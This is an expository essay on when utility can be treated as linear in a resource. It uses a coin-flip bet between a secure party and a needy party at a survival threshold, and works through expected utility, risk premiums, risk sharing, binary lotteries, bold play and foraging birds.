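# Linear utility in resources, and bets where someone's survival depends on the resource

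## What it means to assume that utility is linear in a resource

Many problems in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, assume that utility is linear in money or another resource. This means that each additional unit is worth the same to its owner, however much they already have, so the best bet is the one with the highest average payoff. The assumption is often harmless, but it fails when someone needs a certain amount of the resource to stay alive. Two people can then have good reason to respond differently to the same bet.

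In an example bet, the bettor gains 3 units of a resource, such as money or food, if a fair coin lands heads and loses 1 unit if it lands tails. Two people can each accept or decline the bet. Either of them dies with less than 1 unit, so 1 unit is their survival threshold. S, the secure party, holds 10 units, and N, the needy party, holds exactly 1.

| | Holds now | After heads | After tails | Average of the two |
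|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10 | 13 | 9 | 11 |
| N | 1 | 4 | 0 (dies) | 2 |

The expected value of a bet is its probability-weighted average payoff, in units of the resource. Here it is ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = +1 for both S and N. An agent who ranks bets by expected value alone is risk-neutral, and a risk-neutral N would accept this bet as readily as a risk-neutral S. But expected value doesn't reflect that S faces a small gamble at good odds, while N faces an even chance of death in exchange for an even chance of three more units.

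### Utility and the shapes it can take

In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, first published in Latin in 1738, Bernoulli (1954) traced the expected-value rule to the premise that a risk should be judged only by its terms, regardless of who takes it. He imagined a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. Since the ticket is the same for both men, the difference has to lie in how useful the ducats are to each of them. Bernoulli therefore proposed averaging the utilities of the payoffs instead of the payoffs themselves.

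A utility function, in the modern sense, assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers the option with the higher probability-weighted average of these numbers. Economists call this average the option's expected utility. The shape of the graph of utility against the amount of a resource the agent holds determines how the agent treats risk.

Utility is linear in a resource when the curve of utility against the amount of the resource is a straight line. Ranking bets by expected utility then gives the same order as ranking them by expected value. Bernoulli noticed that if utility is directly proportional to gain, his rule gives the same results as the older rule of using expected value.

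When each further unit adds less utility than the one before, the utility curve is concave. Bernoulli proposed a curve of this kind. He supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. If two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on a fair coin toss, each will finish with 50 or 150, an average of 100. With logarithmic utility, that prospect is worth only as much as having √(50 × 150), or about 87 ducats, for certain, so taking the fair bet leaves each player worse off by the equivalent of about 13 ducats.

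When each further unit adds more utility than the last, the curve is convex. Bernoulli gave an example of this, a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. Another thousand leaves him in his cell and the thousand after that gets him out, so over this range the later ducats are worth more to him than the earlier ones. Bernoulli called such cases "exceedingly rare exceptions" and built his theory for the usual case. N's position is much like the prisoner's, except that N already has the amount needed and could lose it.

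### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern justified averaging utilities by deriving it from conditions on an agent's preferences. *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation* (Schmeidler and Wakker, 1990) gives a compact version with three axioms. The agent compares lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes and their probabilities.

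1. The agent can rank any two lotteries (ties allowed), and the rankings never run in a circle.
2. If the agent prefers P to Q and Q to R, then P with a small enough chance of R mixed in still beats Q, and R with a small enough chance of P mixed in still loses to Q. This is the continuity axiom.
3. If the agent prefers P to Q, the preference survives when some unrelated event might cancel both and put the same third thing in their place, with the same probability in each case. This is the independence axiom.

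Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if to maximise the average of some utility function. Philosophers still argue over the conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility theory.

Accepting all three axioms doesn't commit someone to a utility function of any particular shape in money. Suppose two people hold 10 units each, and someone offers them a coin toss between finishing with 25 and finishing with 1. The first has linear utility, values the toss at its average of 13 units, and accepts. The second has Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, values the toss at √(25 × 1) = 5 units, and refuses. Both satisfy the axioms. So the claim that rational agents maximise expected utility doesn't support the claim that they maximise expected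 money, although the two are easy to confuse.

The theorem fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main article on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, uses an umbrella to show why the order alone is not enough. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6, and the utilities are 5 for carrying the umbrella and staying dry, 0 for getting wet, and 10 for walking dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home is now better, by 4.4 to 4. One can add a constant to every utility, or multiply them all by a positive number, without changing which option is better. Decision theorists describe this by calling utility a "linear scale",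 which has nothing to do with whether utility is linear in money, since logarithmic utility is on a linear scale too.

### The utility function for N and S

To keep the bet between N and S exact, give both of them this utility function, where x is the number of units a person ends up with:

u(x) = 0 if x is below 1
u(x) = L + x if x is 1 or more

L is the value of being alive, measured in units of the resource. Below the threshold, the person is dead and any remaining fraction of a unit is worth nothing. At the threshold, utility jumps by L + 1, and each further unit of the resource adds one unit of utility. For a person who will survive every possible result, the function is therefore linear, as the textbook assumption requires.

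The utility function as a whole is neither concave nor convex. From 0 to 1, the first half-unit adds nothing and the second adds L + 1, which is the prisoner's convex pattern. From 0 through 1 to 4, the first unit adds L + 1 and each of the next three adds only 1, which is concave. N's holdings are at 1, where the slope changes, and whether N should take the bet depends on how large L is.

The 0 for death is a convention, since one could add any constant to the whole function. The ratio between differences in utility is meaningful. Here, the drop in utility from 1 unit to death is L + 1 times as large as the gain from 1 unit to 2.

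The continuity axiom requires putting a life on the same scale as money, at least for the chooser's own trade-offs, though some readers will object to this. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, an essay defending the axioms, discusses the example that critics find most absurd: if you prefer $50 to $40, there must be some tiny probability of dying today that you would accept to get the $50. It argues that people show this preference whenever they drive an extra mile to save $10. Under the function above, if a unit is a dollar and L is 1,000,000, a person prefers $50 with a probability p of death to a guaranteed $40 as long as p is below 10 ÷ 1,000,050, or roughly 1 in 100,000. We can reverse the calculation to find L from the risks that someone will actually take.

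Decision theorists often skip that step and assign a dollar value directly. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) does this in its version of the smoking lesion problem, where a hidden condition causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Smoking is worth the equivalent of $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth the equivalent of $1,000,000. L serves the same purpose for N and S.

A finite L is still a substantive choice, because it means that some prize is always large enough to tempt N. On Bernoulli's logarithmic curve, by contrast, utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, and he concluded that a man who risks his entire fortune "acts like a simpleton", however great the possible gain.

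The function makes two further simplifications. The first is that death depends only on how much of the resource a person holds. Schmeidler and Wakker point out that the value of a family's income may depend on whether the head of the family is alive. If people could die for reasons unrelated to the resource, u would need a second input. The second simplification is that N and S share one function on one scale, so a point of N's utility counts the same as a point of S's. The theorem covers one agent's preferences at a time and doesn't provide a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if utility just measures preference, nobody can assume that Alice's 10 equals Bob's 10.

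### Three quantities that utility might be linear in

"Assume linear utility" can mean that utility is linear in any of several quantities, and an argument about one quantity may not apply to another.

The linearity assumption usually concerns the amount of a resource that one person holds, which is the case discussed so far. It means that the eleventh unit is worth as much to S as the tenth.

A second candidate is a person's welfare, or how well that person's life goes. Someone might get less and less welfare from each extra unit of money and yet be risk-neutral about welfare itself, willing to stake one unit of it for an even chance of three. Someone else might get the same welfare from every unit of money and still hate to gamble with it. Whether the second person is making a mistake depends partly on what one takes utility to be. The classical utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick took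 it to be pleasure or happiness, which makes anyone who maximises expected utility risk-neutral about happiness by definition. Contemporary decision theorists mostly take it to measure preference, which leaves the question open. *Why you must maximize expected utility* also takes this view, on which utilities express the trade-offs between probabilities that a person will accept and need not track how good each outcome is. It adds, rightly it seems, that a person who feels two differences in value to be about equal should have a very good reason before giving them wildly different numbers.

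The last candidate is the number of people alive. Suppose an agent can either save one of two people for certain or take an even chance of saving both or neither. If value is linear in survivors, the two options are equally good. Many people would prefer to save one for certain, and they could still be risk-neutral about money. Adding up u for N and for S makes value linear in survivors, because two survivors then contribute 2L and one contributes L. This treats each life as having the same worth whatever happens to the others, which is open to dispute.

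The people in that count may include copies. If a machine duplicates someone, two people walk away, each with all the memories and preferences the original had up to that moment. Both are copies, and both continue the same earlier person. One copy could end up with 10 units and the other with 1.

### Why thought experiments stipulate linearity

Authors mostly assume that utility is linear in money to avoid complicating a problem with questions about how much money is worth to someone. Newcomb's problem is the best-known example. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. Evidential decision theorists weight each outcome by its probability given the choice, so with linear utility one box is worth $900,000 and two boxes are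 worth $101,000. Causal decision theorists reply that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and that taking both boxes is $1,000 better either way. The dispute is about which probabilities to use, so discussing whether a second $500,000 benefits someone as much as the first would be a distraction.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) explicitly stipulates that in a valid Newcomb problem, differences in utility are proportional to differences in money. It calls this "just a convenience", because for a chooser with some other utility function, one could change the dollar amounts to keep the same ratios between the utility differences. According to a footnote, some presentations shrink the ratio between the two prizes from 1,000 to 100 or 10, perhaps to make linearity easier to believe. The causal argument hardly needs the assumption, since it works as long as more money is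 better than less.

Now suppose the chooser will die without $1,000 and has no other money. If we move the threshold in u to $1,000, taking one box is worth 0.9 × (L + 1,000,000) to the evidential theorist, and taking two is worth L + 101,000, because the open box alone guarantees survival. If L exceeds 7,990,000, evidential theorists take both boxes too, and the problem no longer separates the two theories. An author can fix this without changing the question about prediction and choice, either by giving the chooser $1,000 beforehand or by making the large prize much larger.

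The bet between N and S can't be repaired this way. If we give N enough units to be safe after a loss, N is no longer needy. If we change the payoffs to suit N, S faces a different bet. The question was how two people with different needs should treat the same coin flip, which either gains them 3 units or loses them 1. Assuming that utility is linear for both of them answers that question in advance.

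## Conditions under which expected value is a good rule

Probably nobody has exactly linear utility over every amount of money they could hold. But many people face bets where ranking by expected value gives the right answer, or one that is wrong by pennies. This happens for various reasons, most of which don't hold for N.

### Small stakes on a smooth curve

A short enough piece of any smooth curve looks straight. In the 1960s the economists John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow worked out how much error this leaves. Suppose someone with wealth w faces a fair bet X, meaning a bet whose average payoff is zero. Its variance, σ², is the average squared distance of the payoff from its mean, so a coin toss that wins or loses 100 has a variance of 10,000. The risk premium, π, is the most the person would pay to avoid the bet:

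u(w − π) = the average of u(w + X)

Now approximate both sides using the curve's slope u′ and its rate of bending u″ at w. The left side becomes u(w) − π × u′(w). The right side becomes u(w) + ½ × σ² × u″(w), because the slope term averages out to zero in a fair bet. Setting the two equal gives

π ≈ ½ × σ² × (−u″(w) ÷ u′(w))

The ratio in brackets is the curvature coefficient. It is zero for linear utility and 1/w for Bernoulli's logarithmic utility. With logarithmic utility and a wealth of 10,000, the formula gives a premium of ½ × 100² ÷ 10,000, or 0.50, for the fair bet of 100. At a wealth of 150, it gives 33.3, while the exact premium is 150 − √(50 × 250), or 38.2. The formula is less accurate at this level because 100 is a large part of the person's wealth.

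If a person's utility curve is smooth, halving the stakes of a favourable bet halves its expected gain but cuts the risk premium to a quarter, so every bet with a positive expected value becomes worth taking once the stakes are small enough. *Expected utility theory problems*, a set of worked exercises, describes a person with logarithmic utility who is offered a bet with a 0.6 probability of winning $100 and a 0.4 probability of losing $100, for an expected value of +$20. With $200 she would pay up to $6.68 to avoid the bet, and with $1,000 she would pay $10 to play. At $256.81 she is indifferent between taking the bet and refusing it.

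The exercises explain this by noting that the second derivative of her utility function approaches zero as she gets richer. That isn't quite enough, because the premium depends on the ratio of u″ to u′. The second derivative of −e^(−w/1000) also approaches zero as wealth grows, but someone with that utility function would pay about 5 to avoid a fair bet of 100 at every level of wealth.

If S had logarithmic utility instead of the function u, taking the bet that gains 3 or loses 1 would be as good for S as having √(13 × 9), or about 10.82, units for certain. The curvature puts this 0.18 below the average outcome of 11, but that reduction is smaller than the bet's expected gain of 1, so S should still accept.

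N holds exactly the survival threshold, so losing a hundredth of a unit is as deadly as losing a whole one. Shrinking the stakes therefore reduces the possible gain but leaves the chance of death at one half. The Arrow–Pratt formula doesn't apply because u jumps at the threshold and has no slope there.

### What curvature can't explain

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that explaining why many people turn down small favourable bets by concave utility has absurd consequences for larger bets. Suppose that, whatever her wealth, a person refuses a coin toss that would lose her $100 or win her $110, and that she does so only because her utility is concave. Then she must also refuse a coin toss that would lose her $1,000 or win her any sum, however large.

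Let D be the utility she would lose if she lost $100 now. Since she refuses the bet, the next $110 can add at most D. She would also refuse if she were $110 richer, so the $110 after that can add at most as much utility as the $100 just below it. On a concave utility curve, that $100 is worth at most 10/11 of the $110 block it belongs to. Each further block of $110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 of the one before, and all the blocks together, even infinitely many, add at most 11D.

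By the same reasoning, each successive loss of $110 lowers utility by at least 1.1 times as much as the one before, starting at 1.1D. Eight such losses, or $880, lower utility by at least about 12.6D, which is more than any gain could raise it.

The argument works even if people refuse the small bet only over a limited range of wealth. This matters because perhaps nobody refuses it at every level of wealth. Someone with logarithmic utility, for example, refuses it only if she has less than $1,100. If someone refuses the bet at every wealth from $880 below her present level to $11,000 above it, the same calculation shows that she would turn down an even chance of winning $2 million or losing $880.

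Rabin suspected that the real cause was loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, with both measured from one's current position. Some economists reply that the axioms of expected utility don't require utility to depend on total wealth, and that the theorem doesn't apply to a utility function over gains and losses. Others think this effectively abandons the theory. Dropping the axioms may not avoid the problem either. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that similar arguments apply to general theories that don't rely on expected utility.

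To justify caution about small bets, anyone who cares about what they end up holding needs something other than a gently curved utility function. N has such a justification, because N's utility changes sharply at a holding of 1. N refuses the bet there but can accept the same bet at a holding of 10, so Rabin's absurd conclusion doesn't follow.

### One risk shared among many people

People can also make a large stake small by dividing it. Imagine a project with an uncertain total return Z, whose variance is σ², and n people with the same wealth and the same curvature coefficient A. Each takes 1/n of the return. The variance of one person's share is σ²/n², so

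premium per person ≈ ½ × A × σ² ÷ n²

total premium ≈ n × ½ × A × σ² ÷ n² = ½ × A × σ² ÷ n

When n people share a fair bet equally, the total cost of the risk shrinks towards zero as n grows. For one person with a wealth of 150 and logarithmic utility, a fair bet to win or lose 100 is as bad as a certain loss of 38.2. If ten such people share the bet, each stands to win or lose 10, and their combined cost is about 3.3. With a hundred people, it is about 0.33.

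*Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (Arrow and Lind 1974, first published in 1970) applies this to governments. Private investors don't generally value an uncertain return at its average, but a government that spreads a project's gains and losses over all its taxpayers can ignore the uncertainty. As quoted in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner 1979), Arrow and Lind attribute this result to dividing each risk among many people, not to the government's ability to pool many investments. Spreading works even for a bet that is never repeated, while pooling relies on good and bad luck cancelling out over many separate bets, which is also how repetition is supposed to help a single bettor.

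The theorem requires the project's return to be independent of people's other income. Let Z be the project's return and x a person's income without the project. A very small share of Z changes that person's utility by the share times their marginal utility, u′(x), so they benefit if the average of Z × u′(x) is positive. When Z and x are independent, this average equals the average of Z multiplied by the average of u′(x). Since u′(x) is always positive, only the expected return matters. *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (Foldes and Rees, 1977) proves the theorem along these lines.

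If a project's returns are not independent of people's incomes, sharing the risk widely doesn't eliminate its cost. Suppose everyone has logarithmic utility and an income of 200 in good years and 100 in bad years, which are equally likely. The marginal utility of income is then 1/200 in a good year and 1/100 in a bad one. A project that returns 120 in good years and loses 100 in bad ones has an expected return of +10, but weighting the returns by marginal utility gives ½ × 120/200 − ½ × 100/100 = −0.2. The taxpayers should reject it, even if it is shared among ten million of them. They should accept the reverse project, which loses 120 in good years and returns 100 in bad ones, because it insures them against bad years, even though it loses 10 on average.

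Foldes and Rees thought the conditions very rarely held. Returns on infrastructure and basic industries tend to follow national income. Everyone gets the whole benefit of a public good, however many people there are. An electricity grid has to grow with the population, so the share per person never becomes negligible. And many projects help or harm a small group, such as the farmers near an irrigation scheme.

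They also pointed out that taxes can create a correlation. The farmers pay tax on their extra income. Suppose the government uses that revenue to cut everyone's income tax. People gain from the cut in proportion to their incomes, so if a person's share of national income varies by chance, their gain from the project varies with it. The correlation can also be negative, and ignoring it then makes the project look worse than it is. *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* keeps the core of the result under narrower conditions. If benefits are independent of the economy's overall ups and downs and go to a large population, a government can discount them at the interest rate on riskless loans.

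A further condition is that no one's share of the risk brings them near a survival threshold. This is easy to miss because the proofs assume smooth utility. Spreading a risk over people at the threshold multiplies the harm. Suppose a hundred people each hold exactly 1 unit, like N, and split a loss of 1 unit equally. Each ends up with 0.99 and all of them die, whereas if one person had borne the whole loss, only that person would have died. If a group of 99 people like S and one like N faces a risk, the 99 should share it among themselves and leave N out.

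### A donor who supplies a small part of a large cause

Someone who plans to give money away has less reason to fear losing it than someone who plans to live on it. For a donor who cares only about the cause, the value of one more unit of money is the good the cause can do with it, which depends on the cause's whole budget.

Suppose a cause receives 10 million a year, and the good it does is logarithmic in that total. One of its donors has 20,000 to give and can win or lose 10,000 on a fair coin toss. The curvature coefficient is 1 ÷ 10,000,000, so the risk premium is about 5. If that 20,000 were all she had, and she meant to spend it on herself with logarithmic utility, the risk premium would be 20,000 − √(10,000 × 30,000), or about 2,680. The donor should therefore be almost risk-neutral with the money she gives, even if she is sensibly cautious with the rest of her money. Some philosophers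 make a similar argument on a much larger scale, treating everything one person can affect as a tiny part of a multiverse.

The argument applies to one donor betting while the rest of the budget stays fixed. But donors to one cause often hold the same shares or work in the same industry, so they tend to have good and bad years together. Suppose 500 donors with 20,000 each provide the whole 10 million, and each bets 10,000 on a fair coin toss. If everyone tosses a separate coin, the gains and losses mostly cancel, and the premium is still about 5 per donor. If one coin decides for them all, the cause gets either 5 million or 15 million, and the premium is 10,000,000 − √(5,000,000 × 15,000,000), or about 1.34 million. That is 2,680 per donor, the same as for somebody spending the money on herself.

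A donor can't fix this alone, but she can take it into account. If the other donors are equally likely to bring in 5 million or 15 million, an extra unit does three times as much good in the bad year. A small bet that gains her 3 units when they all do well and loses her 1 when they all do badly has an expected value of +1, but it only breaks even in the good it does. She should favor bets that pay out when the other donors are losing money. Even giving up 2 units in a good year to get 1 in a bad year is worthwhile, although it loses half a unit on average. So "donors should be risk-neutral" is poor advice for donors who resemble one another. They need to know how their bets correlate with everyone else's.

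The cause may also have its own threshold. If a small clinic closes when its income falls below 50,000, a donor who supplies the last few thousand is in a position much like N's, however wealthy she is.

### Payoffs in chances of a fixed prize

Experimenters often want to test a theory that assumes people are risk-neutral, and they have a way of making the assumption true by construction. They pay people in lottery tickets instead of money. If each ticket gives a 1% chance of a prize M, someone holding enough tickets for a chance p has an expected utility of

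p × u(M) + (1 − p) × u(0) = u(0) + p × (u(M) − u(0))

This is linear in p, whatever the shape of u. Suppose the prize is the 1 unit of food a starving person needs to survive. Each ticket then adds one percentage point to her chance of living, so she should maximise her expected number of tickets, as S would when playing for a dinner. A needy party can therefore be risk-neutral in chances of survival even if it is not risk-neutral in food.

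This requires only that the person prefer a higher chance of the prize to a lower one, and treat a gamble over tickets as equivalent to the overall chance of winning that it gives. For example, a coin toss between 72 tickets and 16 gives a 44% chance of the prize.

People in laboratories mostly aren't risk-neutral. In *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior* (1995; journal version 1999), Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink gave lottery choices and valuation tasks to one group paid in tickets and another paid in money. The ticket group departed further from risk-neutral behaviour than the money group. The gap grew when subjects could easily look up each option's expected value and a measure of its spread, though one would expect this information to help.

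Experimenters largely abandoned the binary lottery method until *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2013). The paper tested the procedure reduced to its essentials and found that tickets produced a statistically significant shift in choices towards risk neutrality.

Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, then tested it on 119 people in Heidelberg, with a prize of 5 euros. In one task, people chose among four options that a coin toss would settle:

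| Option | Average number of tickets | Tickets after tails | Tickets after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safest) | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 40 | 28 | 52 |
| 3 | 44 | 16 | 72 |
| 4 (riskiest) | 42 | 0 | 84 |

Everyone should have picked option 3, but only 34% did, and 58% picked one of the two safer options. The other task was a list of ten choices between a safer lottery and a riskier one that gradually improved. Only 17% switched at the point that maximised expected tickets, and 11 of the 110 people with usable answers got both tasks right. The spread of answers on the ten-choice task did not differ significantly from that of 947 people whom the same laboratory had paid in money. The published version of the study, *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality* (Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos, 2021), again reports that fewer than half behaved as if risk-neutral.

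The stakes were tiny. Choosing option 1 over option 3 lowers the chance of winning a 5-euro prize by six percentage points, an expected loss of 30 cents, and some people may not have thought avoiding that loss was worth the effort. Rabin's theorem suggests another explanation. For sums this small, curvature in the utility function can't explain much caution about money either. The ticket method removes curvature, so if curvature wasn't what made people cautious, removing it should change little.

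Oechssler and Sofianos mention that paying people the average of many draws from the lottery they choose gives better results. None of this refutes the mathematics, but it means that an experimenter who pays in tickets can't assume the subjects are risk-neutral.

### Bets that pay in several goods

With only one good, a person who is risk-neutral about every bet must have linear utility. With two or more, someone can have a concave utility function that bends almost everywhere and still be risk-neutral about a whole family of bets. Kannai, Selden and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Neutrality Regions*, give an example with amounts c₁ and c₂ of two goods, each between 0 and 5:

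U = 600c₁ + 600c₂ − (c₂ − c₁)² − (c₂ − c₁)⁴

The person likes both goods and dislikes having unequal amounts of them. She is risk-neutral about an even chance of (1, 1.5) or (2, 2.5), because the gap between the goods is 0.5 either way. The bet and its average bundle, (1.5, 2), are both worth 2,099.6875 to her. If the second outcome is (2, 3.5) instead, the gap is either 0.5 or 1.5, and she would rather have the average bundle for certain, because it is worth 2,398 to her and the bet is worth 2,396.1875.

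When a person with concave utility faces a bet between two bundles of resources, she is risk-neutral about the bet if her utility changes at a constant rate along the straight line between the bundles, and risk-averse if that rate varies anywhere along the line.

The same thing can happen with saving. Kannai and colleagues describe someone who divides an income of 1 between spending c₁ now and c₂ later, with utility 5.5c₁ + 5c₂ − (c₁ − 0.5)² × (c₂² + 4). Savings return 1.3 or 0.9 times the amount invested, with equal probability. The average return is 1.1, so a unit saved adds an average of 5 × 1.1 = 5.5 through the linear terms, the same as a unit spent now. Her choice therefore depends only on the last term, which lowers utility unless c₁ is 0.5, so she saves half her income. If the possible returns become 2.1 and 0.1, the risk is much greater, but the average is unchanged and she still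 saves half. An observer who saw only this decision could easily conclude that her utility was linear in money.

For N, the difficulty is that different goods may have different thresholds. A bet that pays equal amounts of food and medicine might keep the two in balance, but that doesn't help if the losing outcome contains too little food to live on.

### A checklist for using expected value

Before ranking bets by expected value, it is worth asking:

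1. Could any outcome leave someone below a survival threshold? If so, the arguments from small stakes and from shared risk don't cover that person.
2. Is half the variance times the curvature coefficient small compared with the bet's expected value?
3. If many people share the risk, is every share small, and does the bet pay off independently of their other income?
4. If the money is for a cause, are its other donors exposed to the same risk?
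5. If the payoff is a chance of a prize, is the prize fixed, and do the people choosing care only about their overall chance of winning it?
6. If the bet pays in several goods, does utility change at a constant rate along the line between the possible outcomes?

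## What changes when the resource keeps someone alive

Under the function u, S gets L + 10 by declining the coin toss that gains 3 units or loses 1. Accepting is worth

½ × (L + 13) + ½ × (L + 9) = L + 11

so S should accept. L adds the same amount to both options, so it makes no difference how highly S values being alive. N gets L + 1 by declining, and for N accepting is worth

½ × (L + 4) + ½ × 0 = ½L + 2

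Taking the bet is better only if L is below 2, and someone with an L that low would value being alive less than two more units of food. If N's L is 1,000, N should refuse unless N would gain more than 1,001 units on heads.

Suppose a woman holds half a unit and will die unless she gets more. Someone offers her a 40% chance of 1 unit in exchange for everything she has. Her expected holding would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, so a risk-neutral agent would refuse. But keeping the half-unit has a utility of 0, while the bet is worth 0.4 × (L + 1), so she should accept at any positive L. She should even accept a 1% chance if nobody offers anything better. A survival threshold can therefore justify accepting bets that lower the expected holding, as well as refusing bets that raise it.

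No linear utility function is consistent with all these judgments. If each unit adds the same positive amount of utility, N should accept and the woman with half a unit should refuse. If each unit subtracts utility instead, both results reverse, but S should also refuse, and everyone should prefer 1 unit to 4.

Taking a shorter stretch of the curve doesn't make a straight line fit well either, as it would if the curve were smooth. Any stretch that crosses the threshold, even one a thousandth of a unit wide, contains the whole jump of L + 1. A straight line can't be close to 0 just below the threshold and close to L + 1 at it, so it must be off somewhere by about half the jump or more.

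### How fair bets bring back a slope

Half a unit is worthless under u because its owner can't do anything with it. Suppose she can first make fair bets, of any size and at any odds. If she starts with x, which is less than 1, and ends with at least 1 unit with probability q, her average final holding is at least q. Fair bets keep that average at x, so q can't be more than x. She can reach this limit by staking everything on a chance x of getting 1 unit. The value of holding x is then

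(L + 1) × x, for x from 0 to 1
L + x, for x of 1 or more

Her utility no longer jumps at the threshold, but follows two straight lines that meet there. Below the threshold, each hundredth of a unit adds one percentage point to her chance of living, so she is risk-neutral about bets that leave her between 0 and 1. She now turns down the 40% offer, because a fair bet gives her 50%. She is also risk-neutral about bets that keep her above the threshold, and L matters only for bets that could take her across it.

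N should still accept the original bet only if L is below 2, because losing it leaves N with nothing to stake on a fair bet. But fair bets can change whether N should accept a smaller version, such as a coin toss that gains 0.03 or loses 0.01. Without fair bets, tails is fatal and N should refuse at any positive L. With them, tails leaves N a 99% chance of living. The expected gain is ½ × 0.03 and the expected loss is ½ × 0.01 × (L + 1), so N should accept if L is below 2, as with the original bet. When fair bets are available, reducing the stakes reduces the risk of death in proportion but doesn't make a bad bet worth taking.

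### Bold play when the odds are unfavourable

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied what someone should do when every available bet loses money on average, as casino bets do. Shepp (2009) describes their problem using a gambler who owes the mafia a debt of 1, has less than that, and will die if he can't repay it. If a winning stake of s gains him r × s, their solution, called bold play, is to stake either all he has or just enough to reach 1 if he wins, whichever is smaller. Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy gives him a better chance of repaying the debt, although some others do equally well. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, contrasts bold play with timid play, which means making the minimum bet every time.

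Suppose a gambler with half a unit bets on red in American roulette, a bet that pays even money and wins 18 times in 38.

| Stake on each spin | Chance of reaching 1 | Average total staked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (bold play) | 47.4% | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 25.9% | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 9.4 |

The gambler loses an average of 1/19 of each unit he stakes. Since he ends with either 0 or 1, his chance of success equals his average final holding, which is his starting amount minus 1/19 of the average total he stakes. Making small bets means staking far more in total, which lowers his chance of success. If the odds favour him, many small bets are better by the same calculation, although betting repeatedly creates a risk of ruin over the long run.

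Bold play at this wheel gives a 22.4% chance of survival from a quarter of a unit and a 72.3% chance from three quarters, close to the 25% and 75% that fair bets would give. The chance of survival therefore stays nearly proportional to holdings when the casino is only slightly unfair. The exact graph rises from 0 to 1 without a jump, but its slope is zero at almost every point, so the curvature coefficient isn't useful here.

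Whether it is best to bet boldly also depends on the house's stake limit. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* (Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth, 1972) considers even-money bets. If the limit is 1/n of the target, where n is a whole number greater than 1, the best strategy is still bold play, which means staking as much as the rules and the target permit. If the limit is strictly between two such fractions, such as ¼ and ⅓, bold play may not be best. Inflation gives the gambler another reason to hurry, because the target rises while he plays. Chen's *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* reports a proof that bold play remains best under inflation if the casino pays even money.

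### The foraging rule

Biologists arrived at a similar rule by thinking about small birds in winter. A bird feeds by day and needs a certain reserve of energy, R, to survive the night, when it can't feed. Suppose it can choose between places to feed that differ in the mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ, of the reserve they leave it with at dusk. The biologist David Stephens derived the best choice in 1981, and Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out the steps. If the reserve at dusk follows a normal distribution, then

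chance of survival = 1 − Φ(z), where z = (R − μ) ÷ σ

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so the bird wants z to be as low as possible. Raising σ while keeping μ fixed changes z at the rate (μ − R) ÷ σ². If the mean exceeds the requirement, this rate is positive, and variability lowers the chance of survival. If the mean falls short, the rate is negative and variability helps. With R = 10, the chances of survival are:

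| Mean | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| 8 | 2.3% | 30.9% |

A bird should also accept less food on average if the change in variability raises its chance of survival. A mean of 11 with a standard deviation of 1 gives an 84.1% chance of survival, which is better than a mean of 12 with a standard deviation of 4. A bird that expects 8 with a standard deviation of 1 should switch to a place with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4, because its chance of survival rises from 2.3% to 15.9%.

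Biologists call a preference for the variable option "risk-prone", a term that can mislead. *The two faces of risk* distinguishes two meanings of risk, the possibility of harm and the spread of outcomes. For a bird with a mean of 8, the option with the larger spread has the lower probability of death, so the bird chooses it for safety.

The rule matters most close to the threshold. Lim and colleagues consider a bird that needs a reserve of 1 to survive, and compare a certain reserve with a variable one that has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.33. At a mean of 1.1, the variable option lowers the bird's chance of survival by 38 percentage points. At 1.5 it lowers it by 6.5 points, and at 2.3 by less than a hundredth of a point. A bird with plenty of food can therefore ignore variability, much as S can. Lim and colleagues conclude that an experiment in which well-fed animals show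 no preference isn't good evidence against the rule, because natural selection against either choice would be very weak. This is fair, but it also means that only experiments near the threshold can seriously test the rule.

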